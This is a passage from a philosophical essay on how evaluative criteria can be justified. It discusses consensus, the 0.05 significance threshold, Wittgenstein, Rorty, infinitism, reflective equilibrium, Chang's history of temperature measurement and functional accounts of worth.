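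Defenders of idealised consensus can also reply that a dissenter is right if people would agree with her under ideal conditions. Lumer, in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, attributes this approach to both Habermas and the pragma-dialecticians and summarises the main criticism of it. Their rules for discussion are not tied to standards of knowledge, so people can follow the rules and still agree on a false or unjustified belief. Botting finds an implicit answer in pragma-dialectics, that standpoints on which all participants fully agree will generally be sound as knowledge. But if this is only generally true, some unanimous conclusions can be unsound, so unanimity isn't what makes the rest sound.

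### The 0.05 significance level

All four arguments apply to the threshold scientists commonly use for statistical significance. Suppose researchers give some patients a drug and others a dummy pill, and those on the drug recover faster. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing and the other assumptions of the statistical model hold. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

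In 2014 the American statistician George Cobb asked why colleges teach 0.05 as the significance threshold, and answered that scientists and journal editors use it. He then asked why they use it, and answered that they learned it in college. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) quote him at the start of *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. His circular answers explain how the convention survives, but they would explain the survival of a 0.08 threshold equally well.

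The association brought together more than two dozen experts with different views, 20 of whom met for two days in October 2015. Wasserstein and Lazar recall that points of agreement were fairly easy to find, but points of intense disagreement were just as easy to find. The final statement advises against basing a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The association presents its principles as matters of "widespread consensus", but it also gives reasons for them, so it hasn't merely replaced one appeal to agreement with another. A claim doesn't change from false to true when its p-value falls from 0.051 to 0.049, and a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the study is large enough.

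Statisticians then disagreed about who spoke for them. In 2019 Wasserstein, the association's executive director, and two colleagues published an editorial urging scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant". *Les stats, c'est moi* (2019) relates that many readers took this for official policy, and the association's president, Karen Kafadar, had to explain that it wasn't. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the decade's debates, cites a later statement by Yoav Benjamini and others that significance tests strengthen conclusions when people use them properly, and that thresholds may be appropriate in context. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) lists further proposals, including one to report p-values without a threshold. Someone who wanted to follow "the statistical community" would first have to choose between the many researchers who use 0.05 and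 the statisticians who criticise them, and then among the critics.

In 2018 a group of 72 researchers proposed lowering the significance threshold, which statisticians call alpha, to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They mentioned that a critical mass of researchers now supported the change. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) answered that nobody can identify a critical mass until people have widely adopted a norm. They also called 0.005 "equally arbitrary". That description would have been fair if the proposal had rested only on researchers' support, but it also rested on a calculation.

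### What an independent reason looks like

Suppose that scientists test for 1,100 effects, of which 100 are real, and that their studies have 80% power, which means that each has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They will find about 80 of the real effects. With a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 null effects will also look significant, so about 38% of the 130 significant results will be false alarms. With a threshold of 0.005, there will be only about 5 false alarms among 85 significant results, or about 6%.

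In general, if R is the number of true effects per null effect, the share of significant results that are false is

α / (α + power × R).

Here α is the threshold. Putting in 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1 gives 0.05 / 0.13, which is the same 38%.

This calculation gives a reason to prefer 0.005 that doesn't depend on what anybody accepts. Even if every scientist favoured 0.05, 38% of their significant results would still be false under these assumptions. People can also criticise the calculation by checking each number that goes into it, which they can't do with Cobb's circle.

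Power is one such number. A stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, so keeping power at 80% requires samples about 70% larger. If researchers can't enlarge their samples, power falls to about 50%. The table compares the three cases.

| Threshold and sample size | Real effects found | Real effects missed | False alarms | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
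| 0.05 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.005, samples 70% larger | 80 | 20 | 5 | 6% |
| 0.005, same samples | 50 | 50 | 5 | 9% |

With the same samples, the stricter threshold prevents 45 false alarms but misses 30 more real effects. It is worth adopting only if a false alarm does more than two thirds as much harm as a missed effect. Statistics can't determine whether it does. A false alarm about the benefits of a toxic drug may kill people, whereas in an early search for treatments for a disease that has none, a missed effect may be much worse than a few wasted follow-up studies. The calculation also doesn't show whether 6% is low enough, or why 38% is too high.

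Larger samples raise further questions of value. Lakens and colleagues warn that researchers who spend more on each original study may have less left for repeating other people's studies. Researchers may also avoid studying people who are hard to recruit, such as those with rare genetic variants. In experiments on animals, scientists have to weigh the risk of error against the number of animals they use.

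The remaining assumption is that only one effect in eleven is real. Lakens and colleagues point out that this figure means little until someone says which hypotheses to count, which might be all those in science, those in one discipline or those of a single researcher. The choice matters a great deal, because if half of the effects are real, only about 6% of significant results are false, even at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power. With the same sample sizes, moving to 0.005 would then be worthwhile only if a false alarm were nearly seven times as harmful as a missed effect.

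More direct evidence comes from a large project to repeat psychology experiments, in which 23 of 47 original findings with p-values below 0.005 were replicated, compared with 11 of 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues caution that researchers may have obtained some of the weaker results by reanalysing their data until the p-value fell below 0.05. If so, the strength of the evidence doesn't fully explain the difference.

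"Justify Your Alpha" recommends that researchers choose a significance threshold for each study by weighing costs and benefits, and defend the choice before collecting data. It quotes Ronald Fisher, who did much to popularise 0.05, as saying that no scientist uses one fixed level in all circumstances. Black would have wanted a reason as well as Fisher's name, and Fisher's reason is that the evidence and ideas differ from case to case. A scientist who follows this advice still has to defend her view of how bad each kind of error is, so she hasn't ended the regress. But her critics can now dispute that view directly, which they couldn't do when the only reason for 0.05 was that everyone used it.

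A shared threshold may still help readers who lack time to weigh the costs and benefits of every study, and scientists could agree on one within the range the calculations allow.

### Wittgenstein on agreement in judgments

Some philosophers think the deferral objection requires a justification that is neither possible nor necessary. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that people can share a language only if they agree in many of their judgments as well as in their definitions. He gave the example of measurement. If people kept getting wildly different lengths for the same table, and could never find out who had made a mistake, there would be no such thing as measuring its length. Having a standard of length therefore requires some agreement in results.

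This helps with a problem that Popa raises about applying rules. To apply a rule against preventing people from speaking, a critic needs to know what counts as preventing them. If she adopts a further condition to decide this, she needs to know when that condition applies, and so on. Wittgenstein considered a similar regress, in which each interpretation of a rule needs another interpretation. He concluded that there must be a way of following a rule that doesn't depend on interpreting it. People learn from examples and training, and when they run out of justifications, they act as they have learned to. Examiners likewise can't use clarity as a criterion unless they agree, without consulting a definition, that some essays are clear and others are not.

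But Wittgenstein didn't conclude that agreement decides what is true. He imagined someone accusing him of this, and answered that people agree in the language they use, which is not an agreement in opinions. A table's length doesn't depend on a vote, even though there would be no such thing as measuring if people's results never matched.

He therefore concedes in his reply that agreement is not a reason for choosing one criterion over another. Examiners could agree almost perfectly about which essays are clear and which are original without knowing which quality should count for more. Similarly, statisticians agree on how to calculate a p-value but have argued for years about the threshold. Without agreement on the calculation, there would be no threshold to argue about, but that agreement hasn't settled the argument. Wittgenstein's point works best against someone who doubts all standards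 at once, and the student who wants to know why originality earned her nothing doesn't doubt them all.

### Rorty on justification to a community

The American philosopher Richard Rorty went further in his essay *Solidarity or Objectivity?* (1985). He held that we can say nothing about truth or rationality beyond describing the procedures a society, in practice our own, uses to justify its beliefs. On this view, if a criterion has met every objection anyone can raise, asking whether it is really sound means asking how it looks from outside all communities, a viewpoint nobody can have.

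This gives him an answer to the dilemma about reasons and agreement. On his view, a reason is always a reason for somebody, and it counts as a good one because some community accepts considerations of that kind. Critics who say that the reasons justify a criterion and the agreement adds nothing overlook the agreement already involved in calling them reasons. For example, the calculation about false alarms persuades scientists because they already care about false alarms and accept arithmetic.

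When people call a belief justified but perhaps not true, Rorty took them to mean that a better-informed or more imaginative audience might one day reject it. In his lecture *Feminism and Pragmatism* (1990), he argued that reformers who cannot prove their case by the standards around them often have to invent new ways of describing people's lives before others can see an injustice at all. On this account, a dissenter isn't simply wrong until she persuades her community, because her community doesn't settle what later people will find justified.

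The account has drawbacks, some of which Rorty accepted openly. He called his position ethnocentric because he had no neutral argument to show people with opposite standards that his were better. He also cannot say that the reformer is right before anyone agrees with her, except by imagining a future community that does. That community has to be a better one, since later communities can also be worse, and Rorty judged which were better by the standards of his own community.

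Rorty also gives up the idea that citing a consensus has any special power to justify. If a teacher tells the student that the board agrees on the rubric, and the student isn't persuaded, then on his view the teacher hasn't yet justified the rubric to her. The teacher has to offer something the student can accept as a reason, which is what Black wanted from people who cited Aristotle.

Rorty's view is least convincing where a mistake has effects that don't depend on what anyone believes. If a trial wrongly finds that a drug works and every doctor accepts the result, the drug still won't cure anybody. Rorty could reply that people would learn this only from further trials, which would have to persuade them in turn. That is how they would discover the mistake, but the patients would have stayed ill whether or not anyone discovered it.

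## Whether a chain of criteria has to end

If the board's agreement doesn't justify the rubric, the teacher can still question the argument that led her to look for a justification. She might deny premise 2, that a criterion is justified only by a reason that shows it to be sound, and hold that she may use the rubric until someone finds fault with it. Or she might deny premise 5 and hold that an endless chain or a circle of criteria can provide justification. The philosopher Zalabardo grants for the sake of argument that anyone answering a persistent sceptic must go on forever, argue in a circle or stop without evidence, but he says it is open to question whether this is a problem.

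### Default entitlement

In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), Michael Williams defends a "default and challenge" picture of justification, in which people are entitled to their beliefs until there is a specific reason to doubt them, much as courts presume a defendant innocent. He argues that sceptics mistakenly assume that nobody is entitled to a belief until she has grounds for it. On his view, a challenger needs a reason too, and just asking "why?" is not enough. The regress never starts, because each new question would need its own reason. Robert Brandom gives a similar account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes reasoning as a practice in which people keep track of what each of them is entitled to say, and observes that they treat many claims, such as that there have been black dogs, as needing no support.

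Freeman complained that Toulmin never explained what entitles people to rely on warrants they leave unchallenged. Default entitlement is an explanation, but it depends heavily on what counts as a specific reason for doubt. The student who got 58 asked why clarity counts and originality doesn't, which is more specific than a bare "why?" because she named a quality the rubric leaves out. Her challenge would be stronger if she found an essay that scored well although every examiner thought it poor, or learned that the board had copied the rubric from an exam in another subject.

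It is harder to say whether the existence of a rival criterion is a specific reason for doubt. If it is, few criteria for judging essays or speeches keep their default standing, since most have rivals. If it isn't, two schools could mark by opposite rubrics and both be entitled to do so. That is tolerable as long as "entitled" means only that the teachers aren't at fault. But if both schools want the same thing from an essay, at least one rubric is unsound, and the default doesn't help anyone find out which.

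Somebody also has to decide which doubts are specific enough, and in practice the community usually does. Examiners who think a pupil's schooling has nothing to do with the quality of her essay may dismiss the complaint that their rubric favors pupils from expensive schools. Williams can say they are wrong, but he then needs a standard for doubts that doesn't depend on what the community accepts. Ziobrowski has a related reservation in *Struktury uzasadniania*. He finds Williams's account of justification new and valuable but is not sure it correctly describes how people ought to justify their beliefs.

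Adam Leite tries to answer directly the "persistent interlocutor" who keeps asking for reasons. He connects having a justified belief to being able to justify it responsibly, and claims that this fits what people ordinarily do. In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, Perrine finds the idea promising but argues that it does not solve the problem.

The default helps the teacher because it lets her mark an essay before she has defended every criterion she uses. But it also puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the rubric, who are often pupils who have never seen anyone else's marks.

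### An endless supply of reasons

Peter Klein accepts that every reason needs a further reason and denies that this is a difficulty. His view, infinitism, is that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief as long as no reason repeats. He considers it the only workable alternative to scepticism. If someone stops at a supposedly basic reason, a critic can ask whether reasons of that kind tend to be right. Answering yes gives a further reason, and having no answer makes the stopping point arbitrary. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, replies that foundationalists, who think some beliefs are justified without support from others, can do just as well at making a questioned claim more credible without being dogmatic.

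Infinitists don't expect anyone to recite the whole chain. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, explains that the reasons only have to be available, so people can stop when they have said enough for the occasion. He contrasts this with the regress in a Lewis Carroll story, where the Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles why he should accept its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise then asks the same question about the longer argument, and Achilles makes no progress because he can only add another premise of the same kind.

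Plumer thinks that theorists of argument create such regresses by treating a criterion for judging arguments, such as relevance, as one of the argument's premises. The teacher doesn't make her reasons more relevant by adding "and my reasons are relevant" to her defence of the 58. The student's questions differ from the Tortoise's because each answer adds something new. For example, the student learns something that wasn't in the rubric when she hears that examiners value clarity because readers lose track of the argument in unclear essays.

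But an endless chain of new reasons can still fail to justify anything. An examiner might believe that a good essay has at least ten long words because it has at least eleven, at least eleven because it has at least twelve, and so on. No reason appears twice and each one entails the one before, yet the chain does nothing to justify his preference for long words. Klein therefore requires each reason to be proper for the person to use, but leaves open what makes a reason proper. This requirement rules out the examiner's chain only if there is some further standard for reasons.

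Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have given infinitism some mathematical support. Suppose that a criterion has a 90% chance of being sound if the reason for it is good, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the reason is good with probability x, the probability that the criterion is sound is

0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x.

If the same two figures connect each reason to the next, we can replace x by 0.3 plus 0.6 times the probability that the next reason is good, and repeat this for every later reason. The result is 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.3/0.4, or 75%. So a chain without a first member can still produce a definite probability. Distant reasons barely affect the result. Whether the tenth reason is certainly good or certainly bad changes it by less than one percentage point.

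The weak point is the source of the 90% and 30% figures. Anyone who doubts the chain can doubt those figures too, and nobody has a record from which to estimate them for evaluative criteria.

It is also doubtful that any evaluator has an endless supply of reasons. Someone who knows the rule for addition can solve sums she has never thought of, but there seems to be no comparable rule for producing reasons to value things. The teacher might say that clear essays save readers time, that their time matters because they have other things worth doing, and that those things are worth doing because they help people to live well. Most people would then repeat themselves or say that living well is simply good. In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan asks whether each theory makes justification too easy or too hard to get. Infinitism seems to make it too hard for evaluators. Klein can reply that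 justification comes in degrees, so the teacher is better off after three good answers than after one. That is true, but she could still run out of answers eventually.

### Rules and verdicts that correct each other

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a form of circular justification. People justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that the rules fit the inferences people accept. Goodman thought this circle was a good one because people can revise both the rules and the inferences they accept. They amend a rule if it licenses an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

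Rawls took up this idea in *A Theory of Justice*. He started from considered judgements, which people make confidently and without fear or self-interest distorting their thinking. People look for principles that fit these judgements, then revise whichever side they find less convincing, until the two match. He called the result reflective equilibrium. It is an answer to Chisholm's circle because it gives both criteria and judgements some initial credibility and allows either to be revised, whereas methodists hold the criteria fixed and particularists hold the judgements fixed.

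An examiner might find that a brilliant essay gets a low mark under her rubric because it never settles on a thesis. She adds marks for open-ended exploration. Several essays that merely ramble then get high marks, so she limits the new category to essays that explain why the question is hard. When she rereads the brilliant essay, she decides that part of it rambles too. She has now changed both her rubric and her marks, and she had a reason for each change.

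The standard objection is that a set of judgements and principles can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised it against Goodman in 1980, using the example of the gambler's fallacy. A gambler who commits the fallacy may also accept the general rule behind it when shown it, so his rule and his inferences match even though both are wrong. An examiner's prejudice in favour of expensive schooling could likewise fit both her rubric and her marks.

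Rawls later distinguished a wide equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. This helps the gambler, because he would have to consider probability theory, and a long record of spins would show that wins are no more frequent after losses. The examiner has no equally decisive record to consult. People who start from different judgements may also reach different equilibria, even after considering many rival principles and arguments.

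### Checking thermometers without a known temperature

Scientists faced a similar circle when they began to measure temperature, and they made a lot of progress despite it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, explains the problem. Nobody can observe the temperature of a liquid as a number, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do this they need a law that connects height with temperature, but to test the law they would already have to know the temperature.

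Instrument makers could mark the points where water freezes and boils and divide the space between them into a hundred equal degrees. But thermometers filled with different liquids then matched at both ends and not in the middle. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he thought that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid by convention. On this view, agreement determines what counts as an equal interval. The entry criticizes such accounts for treating the choice of a standard as arbitrary and static.

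In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce a known temperature by mixing water at different temperatures. On his scale, where water boils at 80, equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for instance, should mix to 40. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had supported one doubtful standard with another, because he assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. Dalton remarked that mixing water was of little use until someone had settled the point.

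In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, which he called comparability. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances, so thermometers of one type should agree with each other even if their construction varies. He tested mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and air thermometers filled with air at different densities. For each type, the table shows the gap between readings in the hottest comparison in NYU's notes.

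| Thermometers compared | Readings (°C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and in ordinary glass | 360.50 and 354.00 | 6.50 |
| Air at higher and at lower density | 339.68 and 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Air and a different gas | 320.68 and 317.73 | 2.95 |

Glass expands when heated, and different kinds expand differently, so a mercury thermometer's readings depended partly on the type of glass it was made from. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), a popular account of Chang's work, points out that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct.

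Regnault's test assumed that a real physical property has at most one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. Sextus would have called it a hypothesis. But Regnault could not tell from this assumption which thermometers would pass, so he could not have used it to favour the one he liked. He also used mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in his instrument's thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there barely affected the result.

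Comparability has limits as a test. Two types of thermometer could both have passed and still disagreed with each other, or no type could have passed. Regnault's comparisons also stopped at about 340 degrees and did not establish that air expands evenly. Mapping Ignorance adds that scientists could always have varied another feature of the instruments, so they had to judge when the readings were close enough to build on.

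### Scales that corrected their predecessors

The first standard of temperature was bodily sensation. People trusted early instruments, which showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because the liquid generally rose when things felt hotter. They then used those instruments to correct the sensation. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter although they feel colder.

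Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and is meant to better serve some aim of inquiry, such as precision or consistency. Sometimes a later stage only refines the earlier one, as when numbers replaced "hotter" and "colder", and sometimes it corrects it. Chang compares correction to looking at his glasses while wearing them and seeing that they are scratched.

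William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took the process further by defining temperature without mentioning any particular substance. In his definition of 1854, the temperatures of two bodies stand in the same ratio as the heat that a perfect engine takes in from one and gives out to the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the temperature that such an engine defines. Thomson and James Joule therefore pushed real gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, and the slight cooling of a real gas shows how far it departs from the ideal. From these results they calculated that at 300 degrees above freezing on the new scale, the air thermometer reads 299.59.

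The calculation looks circular, because they had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. NYU's notes attribute one way of handling this to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier. The law for a real gas is pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small correction that depends on the temperature T. Scientists first estimate φ by using the air thermometer's reading in place of T. They then use this estimate in the law to recalibrate the thermometer, and can estimate φ again from the better readings. A small error in the first reading has little effect on the estimate, because φ is inversely proportional to the cube of T in the formula they used. An error of 0.4 degrees near 300°C changes φ by only about 0.2%.

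The scientists would also have had to abandon the procedure if the corrections had grown with each round, or if different gases had led to different temperatures. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction, which, according to the notes, was not enough in principle to show that the corrections converge. Chang argues that nobody could have justified every step, and nobody needed to, as long as each stage led to a better one.

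### What disciplined the process

Regnault cared about agreement between instruments. A unanimous vote for mercury by the scientists would not have closed the 6.5-degree gap. Reading another thermometer also doesn't change what a mercury thermometer shows, whereas examiners may adjust a mark when they learn what a colleague gave.

Isaac explains why numbers make this discipline strict. When a classification causes problems, people can redraw its boundaries, as astronomers did when they decided that Pluto was not a planet. But the distance between 354 and 360.5 is fixed before anyone measures anything. Early thermometer makers found that boiling water gave different readings in different vessels, and redefining "boiling" would not have made those readings equal. They had to find conditions that gave stable readings. Henry Cavendish's solution, quoted in NYU's notes, was to put the thermometer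 in the steam rather than the water.

Isaac's other requirement is that methods with different assumptions converge on the same value. Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in liquid. Robert Millikan estimated it from the charge on oil drops, and for him the jittering was only a source of error. They got similar values, even though an error in Perrin's assumptions about jittering would not have affected Millikan's result in the same way. Isaac infers that convergent and precise measurements reveal stable points in the world that don't depend on human interests. Chang declines to describe the progress as getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a temperature scale with the truth directly. Their disagreement matters little for the regress, because on either view scientists could find out that a trusted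 standard was defective without first having a perfect one.

Convergence can mislead when all the methods are weak. In the late eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his figures were far too high. His critics preferred other methods that gave lower figures. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, says that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". That agreement was a respectable reason to prefer them, but a much weaker one than later scientists had.

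### What judgements of worth may lack

Regnault's test would select some terrible criteria for essays. Examiners would agree almost perfectly on word counts, whatever their training, but might differ by several marks on clarity. Thermometers also had to agree with sensation, because everyone could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice and would have rejected an instrument that reversed them. Readers can likewise tell an excellent essay from an incoherent one, which is enough to discredit word counts. But they disagree about many essays in between, and the middle of the scale is where comparability was used to judge thermometers.

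The principle of single value may not hold for worth, either. A literary critic and an employer can give the same essay different marks without either being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt's work on "Ballung" concepts, whose scope is fuzzy and varies with context. One of their examples is the quality of PhD programmes. They argue that a single scale loses part of what such a concept means, and that people need several measures, chosen according to their goals and values. If essay quality is such a concept, a difference between two examiners' marks doesn't show that either examiner is unreliable.

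Some parts of an essay's worth do allow independent checks. A board could test clarity by asking readers to summarise an essay, timing how long they take, and seeing what they remember a week later. If all three methods gave the same ranking, the board would have good evidence that it was measuring something real. It could then correct its examiners' impressions, much as the first thermometers corrected people's impressions of caves. But the results wouldn't show how much weight clarity should have relative to originality. Unlike Regnault, the board would also have to deal with pupils who know what it measures and write to suit it.

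Some philosophers of measurement propose settling such questions of weight by using the values of the people the measure affects. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* (2025) argues that this proposal fails, partly because its supporters assume without adequate argument that political legitimacy is an addition to ordinary scientific method. Even if the proposal worked, a board would learn from it whose values to follow, but not whether those values were good.

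Epistemic iteration can therefore improve a rubric once people know what they want from it. An employer could keep revising hers by checking how quickly readers grasp a report, and a literary critic could revise his by noticing which essays repay a second reading. Both rubrics might get better for decades without becoming more alike, because the employer and the critic want different things from writing.

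## Deriving criteria from what a thing is for

An employer and a literary critic who want different things from writing might still agree that writing should do whatever it is for. Many philosophers have built on this idea, holding that a thing is good of its kind if it does well what that kind of thing is for. The criteria for judging it then follow from its function. Knives are for cutting, so sharpness is a sound criterion for knives. This view is the main rival to consensus, because a blunt knife cuts badly no matter what people agree on.

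Pedersen proposes deriving criteria for speeches in this way and calls it the Functional Goodness Intuition. He concedes that this is difficult because people disagree about what many things are for.

### Pruning knives, flute players and houses

In the first book of the *Republic*, Plato discusses what makes eyes, horses and pruning knives good. Pedersen quotes the scholar Gerasimos Santas, who finds a three-step procedure in this discussion.

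1. Find out what things of the kind are for.
2. Find examples that do this well and others that do it badly.
3. Find the qualities that enable the good ones to do it well.

These qualities are the criteria. A gardener could sort knives by looking at whether they cut the branch cleanly or tore it, and might discover that the better ones have keen, curved blades. Baird and Thonssen's panel also sorted examples and then looked for what the best had in common, but it hadn't first established what a speech is for, so it had only its own opinion to sort the speakers by.

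Aristotle extended the idea to human beings. He reasoned that a good flute player is one who plays well, and that the good of anything with a function lies in that function. So to learn what a good human life is, we should ask what human beings are for. He concluded that their function is rational activity. His commentator W. F. R. Hardie objected that we have no right to assume that people have a function unless we are prepared to call them instruments designed for some use.

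Houses are an easier case. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that if houses are for sheltering us from the weather, they ought to be waterproof. Likewise, if encyclopedias are for informing readers, their contents ought to be true. Someone who asks why a house should keep out the rain doesn't understand what houses are for, and so doesn't understand what they are.

If Korsgaard is right, the chain of criteria can stop at a fact about the kind of thing being evaluated, and anyone who assumes the opposite has misunderstood what the thing is. This works for houses because hardly anyone disputes what they are for. But the student who got 58 for her essay could say that essays are for exploring a question, and her teacher could say they are for defending an answer, without either of them misunderstanding what an essay is.

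A thing's function also may not account for all of its worth. The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought that if a thing has a job, doing it well is the primary criterion for judging that thing, but not necessarily the only one. Kant held that we can judge something beautiful without thinking of any purpose it serves. A house can be watertight but ugly. If some of what readers admire in an essay is like beauty, we can't derive a criterion for it from what essays are for.

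### Rowland on the purposes of arguments

Pedersen also quotes the American argumentation scholar Robert Rowland, who wrote in 1984 that critics should first identify the function of the activity in which people are arguing and then choose standards for arguments to suit it. Rowland said critics should not borrow these standards from law or science.

*Purpose, Argument Fields, And Theoretical Justification* (Rowland 2006) connects this with field-dependence, Toulmin's thesis that standards for arguments differ between fields. Rowland argues that people form a field because they share a problem, and that they develop standards of evidence and set up organisations because they want to solve it. On this view, a standard is justified if it solves the problem more often than its rivals do. A medical researcher, for example, validates a treatment by curing patients. Rowland's account thus explains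 what makes a standard sound, which Toulmin left unexplained.

Purpose can help set thresholds too. If a cancer is normally untreatable and doctors have to act at once, Rowland thinks it sensible to accept a treatment on weak evidence. If a failed action would do great damage, people should demand much stronger evidence.

Rowland is less convincing when he says that more than two thousand years of use have validated general principles of argument, such as the burden of proof. Long use is weak evidence, since astrology has lasted about as long. But he admits that theorists of argument have seldom provided evidence that their theories work, and he proposes a better test, in which researchers would teach people a theory of argument and see whether they get better at solving real problems.

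His account also depends on people sharing a purpose. He suggests that sociology and psychology lack clear standards because their members pursue several purposes and don't agree on which matters most. Even a field with one intellectual purpose may acquire a second when its members need money, since the research that attracts funding isn't always what best solves the problem.

### Four ways to settle a function

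A function ascription is a claim about what a thing is for. Jean Goodwin, an American scholar of argumentation, warned in *Argument Has No Function* (2007) that it is "easy to talk function talk" and that theorists of argument often assume a function without defending it. For example, Ralph Johnson says that arguments are for rational persuasion, while others say they are for resolving disagreements. Each can then derive criteria that look rigorous but rest on an unsupported assumption.

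Pedersen reconstructed the thinking of four scholars to look for reasons that could support a claim about a thing's function. He found that each scholar decided what a thing is for in a different way.

One way to determine what a thing is for is to ask what its designer intended. The philosopher Larry Wright observed that if a car's windscreen-washer switch leaves the factory broken and nobody ever repairs it, its function is still to turn on the washer. Appealing to intention explains how a thing can fail at its function. On Pedersen's reading, Herbert Wichelns relied on intention when he argued that critics should judge speeches by their persuasive effect. But speakers have various private motives that critics often can't discover. Wichelns avoided this difficulty by describing an ideal designer, the "public man", whose task is to influence people.

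Another way to decide what a thing is for is to ask what its users need, which may differ from its original purpose. For example, a farmer may install a trough to water pigs and then use it only to water flowers. The Danish rhetorician Christian Kock prefers this approach for political debate, which he thinks is for helping citizens make better-informed choices. He complains that cynical commentators assume politicians only want power and then rate them by their skill at getting it.

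The American scholar David Zarefsky objects that many people who watch election debates have already chosen a candidate, and want encouragement or arguments to use on their friends. Pedersen answers that people can use a debate for anything, including entertainment, so actual use can't determine what debates are for. He says Kock has in mind what people need as citizens. That is a reasonable reply, but it relies on a view of what citizens ought to do, and we couldn't establish that view by watching how they behave.

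A thing's history may also explain its function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Philosophers call this the etiological account of function.

Pedersen finds this reasoning in J. Jeffery Auer's essay on the 1960 televised debates between Kennedy and Nixon. Auer described how schools, courts and parliaments had used debate for centuries, and he thought the tradition had lasted because of five features. Opponents confront each other, have equal and adequate time, are well matched, argue about one stated proposition, and seek a decision from the audience. He called the 1960 debates counterfeit because he thought they fully had only one of these features, well-matched opponents. The candidates had equal time, for instance, but Auer thought no one could deal with a great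 public question in three minutes.

The remaining way to decide what a thing is for is to ask what it does best. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett takes this view, on one interpretation of his work. Archaeologists who studied the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, couldn't ask its maker or users what it was for. They decided that it was for calculating the movements of the planets, because it could do this accurately. Dennett adds that if something would have been a bad cherry-pitter, that counts against calling it one.

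Steven Patterson, a philosopher who tried to answer Goodwin, argues partly in this way. He says that many things, including stories and threats, can align people's beliefs, but that argument does so rationally, and that this is its function. One drawback of the approach is that it makes failure hard to explain. Wright's broken switch might be better as a paperweight than as anything else, but no one would describe it only as a good paperweight.

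### One examination with four functions

In a hypothetical national school-leaving examination, pupils write history essays for three hours without books. The ministry designed it to check that schools were teaching the whole syllabus, but universities now use the results to choose students. The examination replaced head teachers' recommendations, and it has survived because parents trust it to prevent favouritism. However, it is best at showing who can remember and write the most in three hours.

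The table shows the criterion that follows from each function, and what each implies about a proposal to double the time allowed.

| What settles the function | What the examination is for | Main criterion | Effect of doubling the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Checking that schools teach the syllabus | Coverage of the syllabus | Better, because more topics fit in |
| The users' needs | Showing universities who will do well | Prediction of university results | Better, if university work is seldom rushed |
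| Its history | Preventing favouritism | Impartial marking | None, if every pupil gets the extra time |
| What it does best | Finding the quickest pupils | Separation of fast from slow | Worse, because slow pupils catch up |

The four approaches can therefore support different verdicts on the same examination, and each leaves room for dispute. Pupils as well as universities use the examination, and pupils may need detailed comments on their mistakes, which an admissions office has no use for. A historian might find that the examination survived mainly because it was cheap, in which case a good examination would be cheap to mark. The ministry should then probably replace the essays with multiple-choice questions.

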